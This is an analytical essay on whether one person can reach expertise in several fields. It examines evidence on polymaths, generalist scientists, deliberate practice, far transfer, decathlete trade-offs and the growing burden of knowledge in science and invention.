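Surveys of the general population can measure smaller achievements. In 2005 the psychologists Shelley Carson, Jordan Peterson and Daniel Higgins published the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which asks people about their accomplishments in ten fields, including music, dance, cooking, invention and scientific discovery. The accomplishments clustered in an arts group and a science group, similar to the pattern in White's clusters of abilities. Someone with an achievement in one art was more likely to have one in another, but the link between arts and sciences was weaker. Most people who take such surveys have achieved little in any of the fields, so the correlations largely reflect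 the difference between doing nothing and doing something modest, and are a poor guide to people at the top.

### Have polymaths become rarer?

Many writers believe that the age of the polymath has passed. An article in the medical humanities journal Hektoen International suggests that until about the second half of the eighteenth century, one person could have read most of the important books in print. It also mentions Peter Burke's book *The Polymath*, which lists 500 polymaths. Such a list cannot show a decline unless we also know how many scholars there were in each period. And when there is more to read, the share one person can read falls, even if people can learn as much as ever.

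Publication records can be used to estimate how common breadth is among scientists, though only a much weaker kind of breadth. Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, sorted the work of 2.3 million scientists into 292 research fields, such as organic chemistry and discrete mathematics. They called scientists generalists if no single field accounted for half or more of their first-authored papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55 per cent in the 1960s to 40 per cent in the 2010s. Among scientists with at least ten papers, 82 per cent never moved into or out of the generalist group during their careers.

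This measure depends on how much a scientist has published. A scientist whose every paper is equally likely to be in any of three fields has only a 2 in 9 chance of covering all three with three papers, and so would probably count as a specialist at that point. After thirty papers, the same scientist would usually count as a generalist. The trend could therefore partly reflect a change in how many papers scientists write as first author.

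Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tried to solve this problem by measuring how quickly each scientist enters new fields. If F is the number of fields a scientist has published in after N papers, then roughly

F ∼ N^β

A higher β means that a scientist's work spreads into new fields faster as they publish more papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers multiplied his number of fields by about 1.65. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, so each doubling multiplied his number of fields by only about 1.17. Using data from 1900 to 2020, Lin and colleagues found that scientists with a high β became rarer in all ten disciplines they examined, especially in the natural sciences.

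So the decline does not seem to be an artifact of the simpler measure, although the same four researchers did both studies. Most of these generalists would not count as polymaths in Cassandro's sense. Publishing in both molecular biology and organic chemistry takes broad knowledge, but it is far from being eminent in both science and literature. Nobody seems to have counted such polymaths by a consistent standard over several centuries.

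### John von Neumann

John von Neumann (1903–1957) is the usual example of a person with many kinds of expertise. In pure mathematics, he founded the theory of von Neumann algebras and proved the mean ergodic theorem, a basic result about the long-run behaviour of changing systems. His 1932 book gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical form. He proved the minimax theorem, the starting point of game theory, in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that established game theory as a field. His 1945 report on a planned computer called EDVAC described a machine that keeps its program and data in the same memory, as most computers have done since.

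Von Neumann did some of this work during the same years. Between 1943 and 1945, he advised the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, published the game theory book and wrote the EDVAC report.

Even so, von Neumann was not the leading figure in everything he worked on. Heisenberg, Schrödinger and Dirac had created quantum mechanics before he gave it mathematical foundations. His proof that no hidden-variable theory could underlie it used an assumption that the philosopher Grete Hermann criticised in 1935 and the physicist John Bell in 1966. In logic, Kurt Gödel reached the second incompleteness theorem before von Neumann did. Many ideas in the EDVAC report came from a team led by the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, although the report carried only von Neumann's name. He left no notable work in experimental science, medicine, law or the arts.

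Von Neumann's case shows that one person can have world-class expertise in pure mathematics, mathematical physics, game theory and computing. These fields all rely on mathematics, so his case is weaker evidence that one person could master a combination like surgery and poetry. Game theory and computing were also so new that he had little earlier work to catch up on.

His case cannot show how common such people are, because writers chose him for being extreme. It also cannot show whether breadth held him back, because nobody knows what he would have proved if he had stayed in pure mathematics. Simon may be the better example of one person reaching the top of two fields. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, each awarded by a separate jury. But much of the work behind both prizes drew on one idea, about how people with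 limited information make decisions and solve problems.

### Early breadth among world-class performers

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, seems to support a different link between breadth and excellence. Across 19 data sets on 34,839 adult international top performers, the very best had practised a wider range of disciplines than those just below them. The review measures this difference using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

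| | Who or what the studies compare | What counts as breadth | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletics | World-class and national-class adults | Organised practice in other sports | 0.51 |
| Science | Nobel laureates and winners of lesser honours | Study, work and hobbies outside the main discipline | 0.58 |
| Music | More and less successful operas by 59 composers | Earlier compositions in other genres | 0.39 |

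These are moderate differences. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.51 means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete has practised other sports more than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64 per cent of the time. For scientists, the figure is about 66 per cent. The world-class athletes had on average practised two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. An earlier meta-analysis of 6,096 athletes, *What Makes a Champion?*, found that only coached practice in other sports made a difference. Games that young people organised themselves had almost no relation to later success.

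The three rows describe different kinds of breadth. A composer who writes both songs and operas, for example, is showing breadth within a single field. The science figure combines two sources. One compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's top national science award, and the other compares 510 laureates with 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the National Academy of Sciences. The second comparison is Root-Bernstein's, so it is not independent evidence, and the problem of longer biographies applies to it too.

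Güllich and colleagues also found that the best adults had often progressed slowly at first. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 62 points lower on the Elo scale at age 14 than players who peaked between fourth and tenth, but 48 points higher as adults. Both gaps are small, since a player with a 62-point advantage would expect to score about 59 per cent against the other. The groups also had only 15 and 9 players. But the pattern was similar for 508 world-class and 420 national-class athletes, and in the citation records of 330 Nobel laureates and 1,595 unsuccessful nominees.

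### Early stars and later stars

The review's most quoted finding is that top juniors and top adults are nearly 90 per cent different people. In athletics, 82 per cent of junior internationals did not reach that level as adults, and 72 per cent of adult internationals had not reached it as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combined the two figures by calculating the share of people in either group who belonged to both, which is about 12 per cent here.

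Early and later performance can be strongly linked even when the overlap is this small. In the bell-curve model, if two scores correlate at 0.7, the top 1 per cent on one and the top 1 per cent on the other are still 84 per cent different by this measure. At a correlation of 0.5, they are 93 per cent different. The review also reports that the top 1 per cent in childhood cognitive tests and the later top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so they would be 80 per cent different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

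The review's own data show how much early success matters. It reports that, in countries with known numbers of athletes, junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other athletes to become senior internationals. That figure is an odds ratio, based on seven samples with about 1.8 million athletes in total. If 18 per cent of junior internationals succeed, it implies that about 0.4 per cent of the others do, which makes junior internationals about 40 times as likely to succeed.

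Both findings can be true because junior internationals are so few. Suppose a country has 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. About 180 of these become senior internationals, as do about 440 of the other 99,000. Roughly 71 per cent of the senior internationals were therefore not junior internationals, even though junior internationals were far more likely than the others to reach senior international level (18 per cent against about 0.4 per cent).

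### Could selection produce the pattern?

Critics think that the negative link between early and adult performance among elites is a selection artefact. Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association". Someone with a weak early record must have been exceptional later to enter the sample. A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, makes the same point about predictors of success in general. Its simulations and longitudinal data on chess players and athletes show that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors among elites. The size of the effect depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite".

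Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They consider two statistical explanations. One is range restriction, which also weakens correlations in studies of hired employees. The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score less extremely the next time. They argue that neither fits the evidence, because early and peak performance are negatively related among the best adults and the same predictors have opposite effects in juniors and adults.

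The review's reply is evidence against the two explanations it covers, since neither would normally turn a positive correlation into a negative one. But it does not answer the critics, because selection can produce that same reversal.

The critics' argument also assumes that a good early record can make up for a weaker adult one in getting someone into the sample. In the bell-curve model, selecting people on adult performance alone would not reverse the correlation. Reader comments on the newsletter The Common Reader recommend that design, starting with elite adults and looking back at their early years. The athletics studies are already close to it, since they define both world class and national class by adult results. Nobel nominees may fit the criticism better, because a reputation made early in a career could help someone get nominated.

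Choosing people on adult results does not solve the problem if abilities depart from the bell-curve model. In this invented example, 10,000 children practise one sport and another 10,000 practise several:

| | Children | Peak at national class | Peak at world class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sport | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Several sports | 10,000 | 20 | 4 |

Of the 14 world-class adults, 29 per cent practised several sports as children, compared with 17 per cent of the 120 national-class adults. A study of only these elite adults would correctly report that the world-class ones were more likely to have practised several sports. But among all the children, those who practised one sport were two and a half times as likely to become world class as those who practised several. The study would not show this because it leaves out the 19,866 children who reached neither level, and practising several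 sports did harm mostly by keeping children from becoming elite at all.

The real numbers could also favour broad practice. To find out, researchers would have to follow large groups of children with broad and narrow practice from the start and count how many in each group reach the top. The figure of 49 comes from such a comparison for early performance, but the review has no equivalent figure for breadth. It does report that young athletes with more practice in other sports perform worse at that age, and that such practice makes almost no difference among adults below elite level. *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*, on Rutgers University's youth sports site, points out that a negative correlation in an elite-only sample does not support slogans like "Early success hurts you".

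The differences in these elites' early breadth are therefore probably real, at least in athletics, where the samples are large. But they are weak evidence that breadth helped anyone reach the top.

### Breadth on the way to one peak

Even if early breadth helps, these studies measure success in only one discipline. A swimmer who played football and did gymnastics as a child may have been ordinary at both. So the review is not direct evidence for or against the joint-top claim.

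Güllich and colleagues propose three explanations for why breadth might help. First, trying several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them best, in which case the others are useful mainly because people can rule them out. Second, early variety may reduce the risk of injury, burnout or getting stuck in a discipline one no longer enjoys, which also requires no lasting skill in the others. Third, varied practice may make people better learners. This would matter most for broad competence, because better learners could presumably also learn a second field faster, but it depends on far transfer, which the review does not test directly.

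Scientists who keep changing fields are closer to having several kinds of expertise at once. Among 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, Lin and colleagues found that the broadest quarter published less each year than the narrowest quarter. But the broadest group's papers were more likely to be among the 5 per cent most disruptive, meaning roughly that later papers cite them without citing the earlier work they built on. Selection may contribute here too, because a scientist who publishes little might need unusually striking papers to stay in the profession for 40 years. The sample could therefore lack generalists whose papers were few and ordinary.

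Risha and colleagues also asked whether it matters if the breadth is in one person or spread across a team. They compared interdisciplinary teams made up entirely of generalists with teams made up entirely of specialists. After adjusting for team size, year and experience, the odds of a highly disruptive paper were 31 per cent higher for the generalists. As the number of fields in a team rose from three to ten, the specialists' chance of producing such a paper fell from 5.5 to 4.3 per cent, while the generalists' chance stayed about the same. Scientists were not assigned to teams at random, so generalists may simply choose different problems. But if the advantage is real, combining several kinds of knowledge in one person has a benefit that a team of specialists lacks, even when none of the generalists is the best in any of the fields.

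## Practice, transfer and the cost of expertise

Anyone who wants to be an expert in several fields has to spend years learning each one. A second field would take less time if expertise in the first carried over, and more if that expertise interfered or faded while the person was learning the second. Psychologists have studied expertise most closely in chess, where ratings measure skill unusually well.

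### What a chess master has learned

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. Masters could also look at a position from a game for five seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back from memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and positions in which they had shuffled the pieces at random.

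On the first attempt at the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that a master recognises familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, and remembers each group as one item. If short-term memory has room for about five items, and each item is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 to 25 pieces. Someone remembering the pieces one by one would manage about five, close to the beginner's four.

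To locate these groups, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. When a player placed several pieces after a single glance, each usually followed the last within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks. The master's advantage did not depend on remembering particular games. In a further test with nine positions from a puzzle book, the master recognised four but recalled them only slightly better than the others (83 per cent of the pieces, against 79 per cent).

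The experiment was small, with three players and only two random middle-game positions each in the memory test. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) revised one of its results, finding that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material. This fits the chunk explanation, since a shuffled board will still contain a few small familiar groups by chance.

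Chunks are specific even within chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players remembered and solved positions from their favourite openings much better than those from openings they did not play. The difference was about one standard deviation of skill, so a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play like an ordinary master. Since this knowledge helps so much less in unfamiliar openings, it is unlikely to help much in an unrelated field such as medicine.

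The chess experiments give reason to expect that each new field will take a lot of learning, but they don't show that people run out of capacity to learn. The tight limit they found was on short-term memory, and it applied to both the master and the beginner. A master's long-term memory holds tens of thousands of chunks, and the experiments did not test whether storing them leaves less space for anything else.

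### Practice and ability

In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued that differences in deliberate practice largely explain differences in how well people eventually perform. Deliberate practice consists of exercises designed to improve performance, usually with feedback, and excludes playing for fun or doing routine work. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014) report in *Facing facts about deliberate practice* that, after excluding measurement error, it accounted for about a third of the variance in chess and music performance.

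Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, gives the results of a larger meta-analysis from 2014, which covered more than 11,000 people:

| Field | Share of variance that deliberate practice accounts for | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 |

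Ericsson thought that this analysis counted too many activities as deliberate practice. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* cites a reanalysis by Ericsson and Harwell that kept only the studies meeting stricter criteria. In that reanalysis, practice accounted for more than half of the variance after correction for measurement error. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* compares the rival meta-analyses and concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variance. The estimates differ partly because the two sides count different activities as deliberate practice.

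These percentages do not measure how much practice a person needs. The figure for professions, for example, does not mean that surgeons could do without medical school. All surgeons have had years of training, so that shared training cannot explain the differences between them. Performance at work is also harder to measure than the result of a chess game.

The amount of practice distinguishes people less well among top performers. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* reports that it predicted performance among athletes below elite level but did not reliably separate elite athletes from one another. Güllich and colleagues found that world-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes. Selection could contribute to this, because an athlete who has practised relatively little probably needs unusual talent to become elite.

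General ability also predicts chess skill, though only modestly. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 people in total. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad mental abilities was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance. The correlation was 0.35 for numerical ability but only 0.13 for visual and spatial ability, which might seem more relevant to chess.

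Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones, and at 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults. This pattern fits Ericsson's argument that experts acquire methods that gradually make general ability irrelevant. However, the lower figure for ranked players is weak evidence that ability matters less to them, because a narrower range of skill could also produce it. If reasoning and chess skill follow bell curves and correlate at 0.32 overall, the correlation among the top tenth of players by skill is also 0.14.

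Vaci, Edelsbrunner and Stern (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, tracked chess players through their careers and found that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. The study covered only 90 tournament players, aged 10 to 77, according to Neuroscience News' *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess*. If the result holds in other fields, general ability helps people become competent in several of them, because a fast learner reaches a given standard sooner and has more years left to learn something else.

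### Does learning one field help with another?

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that training in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Someone who can drive one car can soon drive another, an example of near transfer. Their theory implies that far transfer, between tasks with little in common such as Latin and mathematics, should be rare.

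Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and that skilled musicians also tend to score well. These differences don't show that training in chess or music raises cognitive ability, because people with high ability may be more likely to take up these activities and do well at them. To test whether the training has an effect, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others.

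Sala and Gobet combined such experiments on children and young adolescents, measuring the effects on school subjects and on general abilities such as reasoning. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations for chess lessons, 0.16 for music lessons and 0.12 for working-memory training. Many of the studies behind these averages used a passive control group, which carried on as usual. Children in the trained group might then do better because they were excited by something new or expected to improve. An active control group does another activity, so it should get the same boost.

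Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations in studies with passive control groups, enough to move a child from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. In studies with active control groups, the effect was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.12). The effect of working-memory training was 0.18 with passive control groups and 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) with active ones. Only one chess study had an active control group, and the effect in that study was 0.10.

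In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) then combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. These included studies of adults and of video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12, but it fell to 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Results varied between kinds of training no more than expected by chance, so none seems to be an exception.

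Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group affects how effective working-memory training appears. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis that found it made no difference. But the same review describes the evidence for far transfer as practically non-existent, so this disagreement does little to strengthen the case for it.

These results count against a strong form of mutualism, in which any improvement in one ability spreads to all the others. They are weaker evidence about experts, because the training was much shorter than a career and the outcomes were mostly test scores and school subjects. No experiment has tested whether ten years of practising law makes people learn chemistry faster. A lawyer may have learned how to find a good teacher or to persist through slow progress, which could help with chemistry without raising any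 test score. The existing experiments give no reason to expect this benefit to be large.

Training on one task can improve performance on similar tasks, an effect called near transfer. Sala and Gobet found that working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with active control groups. People who choose related fields can therefore save some time, as von Neumann presumably did by working in fields that all used mathematics. Whether training a machine in one field helps it in another is a separate question.

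### How many fields fit into one career?

A simple time budget shows how learning speed and transfer limit breadth. All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose someone has a 40-year career with 1,250 hours a year for serious learning, or 25 hours a week for 50 weeks. That gives T = 50,000 hours. Suppose also that reaching expert level takes a typical person H = 10,000 hours per field, and that an abler person learns f times as fast. The number of fields is then

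n = fT/H

A typical person (f = 1) can master five fields, and someone who learns twice as fast can master ten. If every field after the first takes 30 per cent less time because it overlaps with earlier ones, the typical person can master six.

The number of fields a person can master depends on how many hours each one takes. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that chess masters had put in anywhere from slightly more than 3,000 hours of deliberate practice to more than 23,000. The same 50,000 hours would cover 16 fields at the lower figure and two at the higher. The number also depends on the standard of competence. If 2,000 hours are enough for useful competence, a typical person could be competent in 25 fields.

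So far the calculation assumes that people keep a skill for ever without using it. Suppose instead that each field a person has mastered needs some hours of upkeep every year, which come out of the same 1,250. If upkeep is m hours per field and the person already has k fields, learning the next one takes

H / (f(1,250 − km)) years

Adding up the years until the career ends gives these totals:

| Upkeep per field | Fields for a typical learner | Fields for someone twice as fast | Most fields anyone could maintain |
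|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 100 hours a year | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 250 hours a year | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Upkeep reduces the advantage of learning quickly. If upkeep takes 250 hours a year per field, someone who learns twice as fast gains only one extra field, and even an instant learner could not maintain more than five. Only lower upkeep or more hours would raise that limit. If abler people also forget more slowly, as Vaci and colleagues' findings on older players might suggest, their advantage would be larger than the table shows.

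A person's later fields may also take longer to learn than the first. Gobet and Campitelli, cited by Burgoyne and colleagues, found that players who started chess by the age of 12 had a 24 per cent chance of reaching international level, compared with 2 per cent for those who started later. Early starters usually have more years to practise, but two studies that controlled for the amount of training still found that they reached higher ratings. If this is true of other fields, someone who takes up a new subject at 45 will need more than the standard number of hours. The number of hours needed can also rise as a field accumulates knowledge.

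Even so, under most of these assumptions a person has enough hours to become expert in several fields, so a shortage of time is probably not the main reason most experts have only one.

### Does expertise get in the way?

Expertise could also have drawbacks besides the time it takes. In 2010 the management researcher Erik Dane argued that experts can suffer from cognitive entrenchment, in which their knowledge of a field becomes so stable that they struggle to adapt or think of new approaches. Dane suggested that attending to things outside the field could reduce the problem. If so, a second field might make someone more flexible in the first.

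Knowing a familiar solution can keep chess experts from seeing a better one. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players positions with two solutions, one well known and one less familiar but better. Many strong players found only the well-known one, although they could find the better one when the familiar solution was not available. The effect reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But stronger players were less affected, and the very best usually found the better solution.

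Güllich and colleagues' opera data show a similar pattern. Experience in other genres was associated with success, but an opera tended to be less successful the more operas its composer had already written in the same genre. The review also cites research on scientists, artists and film directors whose runs of unusually successful work followed several years of work in other disciplines, genres or styles. Entrenchment might explain both findings, but so might a tendency to use one's best ideas in a genre first, or to keep experimenting until one finds something that suits.

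These examples all concern a person's existing field of expertise. For the capacity claim, we need to know whether expertise in one field makes a person worse at another. The best evidence comes from London taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets before they qualify. In a 2011 study, Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire tested the same trainees before and after this training. Those who qualified became better than a control group at judging how London landmarks lie in relation to one another. But they were worse at redrawing an abstract figure from memory after a delay, although the groups had been similar at the start. This disadvantage was in a closely related kind of memory, and the study did not test whether the training would make people worse at unrelated work such as law or music.

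Skills also fade when people stop using them. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations from its level at the end of training. Many of the tasks were much simpler than a profession, and people had often learned them quickly. Knowledge that took years to acquire can last longer. In a 1984 study, Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or university up to 50 years earlier. They forgot much of it in the first three to six years but kept most of the rest for decades, and those who had learned more remembered more.

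A doctor who leaves medicine for ten years would therefore probably be unfit to practise at first, but would not have to start again from nothing. The knowledge would fade from disuse whether the doctor spent those years on physics or on gardening, so the loss would come from a lack of time spent maintaining it rather than from a conflict between medicine and physics.

### Decathletes as a measured case

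Few people take comparable tests in many professions, but decathletes compete in ten events, some of which make conflicting demands on the body. Sprinting benefits from fast muscle fibres that tire quickly, while the 1500 metres benefits from slower fibres that resist fatigue. In 2002 Van Damme and colleagues looked for such trade-offs in 600 world-class decathletes. Across all the athletes, those who did better in one event tended to do better in others. The trade-offs appeared only among athletes of similar overall standard.

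Walker and Caddigan object to adjustments of this kind, and comparing athletes with similar totals does introduce the fixed-total artefact. If ten events have equal spread and all athletes have exactly the same total, the average correlation between events is about −0.11 even if none of the events conflict.

We can use Walker and Caddigan's college data to estimate how much of an apparent trade-off comes from this artefact. Speeds in the 100 metres and the 1500 metres correlated at +0.23 among all athletes. If scores follow bell curves, the correlation among athletes with the same total standard score would be about −0.25. If the events did not conflict at all, and scores were related only through general athletic quality, the correlation among athletes with the same total would still be about −0.15, based on Walker and Caddigan's estimates of how strongly each event depends on that quality.

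The artefact therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the apparent conflict between the two races. For the shot put and the 1500 metres, the same calculation gives −0.32 with the real data and −0.16 without any conflict, so the artefact accounts for about half. These figures are rough because decathlon points are not standard scores and Van Damme and colleagues' athletes were much better than the students. But they suggest that trade-offs among athletes of similar standard exist but are considerably smaller than they look.

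Even the real part of the trade-off may come from how athletes divide their training time rather than from their bodies. An athlete who trains more for the shot put has less time to train for running, and personal bests cannot separate this effect from that of muscle fibres. The estimate is also uncertain. Walker and Caddigan's corrected correlation between the 100 metres and the 1500 metres was −0.07, with an error interval from −0.16 to 0.02. In data on 28 soccer players, they found a positive correlation between a 40-metre sprint and a 1500-metre run, but the sample was too small to be sure of the sign.

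Walker and Caddigan also work out what a correlation of −0.07 would mean in race times. If a change in an athlete's body took 42.7 seconds off their 1500-metre time, enough to move them from the middle of the college decathletes to the top 2.5 per cent, it would add only 0.064 seconds to their 100-metre time. At the leading college championship in 2014, that would have dropped a decathlete by an average of 1.5 places in the 100 metres. Most decathletes would gladly accept that trade, but in an Olympic 100-metre final, 0.064 seconds can decide whether a sprinter wins a medal.

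## Specialisation in the careers of scientists and inventors

Scientific fields keep growing, which makes it harder to budget the hours a person needs to learn several of them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied how this growth affects the careers of scientists and inventors.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, starts with a simple ratio. If a person has time to learn a fixed quantity Q of papers, and the world's stock contains N, the share that the person can know is

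s = Q/N

If Q is fixed, this share shrinks as fast as N grows. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and their annual output had been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it every 13 years. If the whole stock grows at that rate, someone who learns as much as a predecessor did 40 years earlier will know a share of it less than an eighth as large.

Counting papers exaggerates the burden, because many papers repeat one another or become obsolete, and textbooks condense much of the rest. The fuller model, from Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, leaves open whether the burden grows at all. It pictures knowledge as a circle, with subjects arranged around it. D is the depth of knowledge, meaning how much there is to learn before reaching the frontier, and b is the share of the circle that an inventor learns. The cost of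 the inventor's education is

E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. In a growing economy inventions earn more, so it pays to study for longer, and the total amount learned (bD) rises. Breadth falls only if depth rises faster than that. If inventors learn 1 per cent more each year while depth grows by 2 per cent, breadth shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, although each generation knows more than the one before.

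Inventors with narrower knowledge need more partners. An idea that spans 30 per cent of the circle requires two people if each covers 20 per cent, and three if each covers 10 per cent.

The model also predicts that, at any one time, inventors in deeper fields are more specialised and work in larger teams. Inventors move into the more rewarding fields until lifetime incomes are equal, and they then study for equally long in every field. The same amount of study gives them less breadth in a deeper field.

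### Tests on inventors

Jones tested these predictions on US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and took birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors from a public website.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | 1985–1999 | Up by about 0.66 years per decade |
| Inventors per patent | 1975–1999 | Up from 1.70 to 2.25 |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different field | 1975–1993 | Down by about 6 per cent per decade |

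Team size rose in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined, and field switching fell in 34 of them, although the fall was statistically significant in only 20. Comparisons between categories also fit the model. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of the 36 categories, while average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. The similar ages are weaker evidence than they look, because Jones counted only first patents within an age range of about ten years, which keeps the averages close together. Jones restricted the range to avoid mistaking older inventors for beginners.

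The measure of switching covers only people who invented alone, because the field of a team's patent may not be the field of each member. Selection could therefore affect the result. As teamwork spread, people with broad projects may have joined teams and left the narrower projects to those who still worked alone. Solo inventors would then switch fields less often even if nobody had become narrower. Jones later reported that inventors in teams switched fields as often as before. He takes this as a sign that teams make up for their members' narrowness, but it is also consistent with selection.

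These fields are also narrow, since the patent office divides technology into more than 400 classes. Inventors switched classes between roughly half of their consecutive solo patents, but an inventor who switches may be using much the same knowledge in both classes.

### Later starts for the most successful

If inventors have more to learn, they should also make their best contributions later. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work and 286 inventors made breakthroughs listed in almanacs of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

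Part of this rise came from an ageing population, not from learning, because there were more older people to make discoveries. Jones used American census data to separate this effect from changes in how productive people are at each age. The ageing population accounted for about 40 per cent of the trend, and later starts accounted for the rest. The estimated age at which these people began active research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and they did not make up for it by being more productive later in life.

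Two further results suggest that training causes the delay. Laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a world war broke out finished the doctorate about two years late, so they had to make up the lost training. Their great achievements also came two to three years later in the case of the Second World War, but the First World War had little effect on when they came. In physics, the ages at doctorate and at great achievement both fell early in the twentieth century, reached their lowest point in the late 1920s, just as quantum mechanics became an established theory, and then rose again. Jones suggests that young physicists had less to learn before reaching the frontier because quantum mechanics had made much of the older theory unnecessary.

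### Objections to the burden of knowledge

Universities and funders could have produced similar trends. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* cites US National Institutes of Health (NIH) figures showing that the average age at which researchers with PhDs won their first NIH grant rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. Scientists who have to wait that long for funding will start independent work late, regardless of how much there is to learn.

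Jones replies that the age of great achievement also rose among economists, who seldom need large grants. He also argues that people who train for longer would normally end up with broader expertise, so longer training combined with narrower expertise is hard to explain unless the distance to the frontier has grown. This is a good argument against any explanation that covers only the delay. It is weaker against institutional explanations in general, because a long queue for academic jobs would lengthen training, and cautious reviewers who favour familiar work would keep people narrow. The dip in physics is harder to explain by institutions, but it comes from the prizewinners of a single field.

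Another objection is that knowledge does not always accumulate. After Copernicus and Kepler, astronomers no longer had to master the elaborate system of circles that Ptolemy's followers had built up over centuries. People can also use knowledge they don't have. For example, a biologist can rely on an electron microscope without being able to build one. Jones accepts the first point and says that scientific revolutions and better teaching could reduce the burden. Both objections show that N is a poor measure of what a newcomer has to learn, but not that the amount has stayed constant. The patent trends suggest that it grew in the late twentieth century.

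### The pivot penalty

The burden of knowledge should make it costly for an established researcher to move. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 with Jones as one of the authors, measured this cost for 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million US patents. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with those that the same author's papers cited over the previous three years. If the two lists of citation counts are the vectors **new** and **old**, then

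pivot size = 1 − (**new** · **old**) / (|**new**| |**old**|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One who had been modelling urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. A researcher on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51, and one who had already studied a coronavirus in camels scored 0.18.

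Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those farthest away. Papers close to earlier work were also three to seven times as likely to pass the highest citation thresholds, up to the top 1 in 1,000, so distant moves do not seem to be gambles that usually fail but occasionally succeed hugely.

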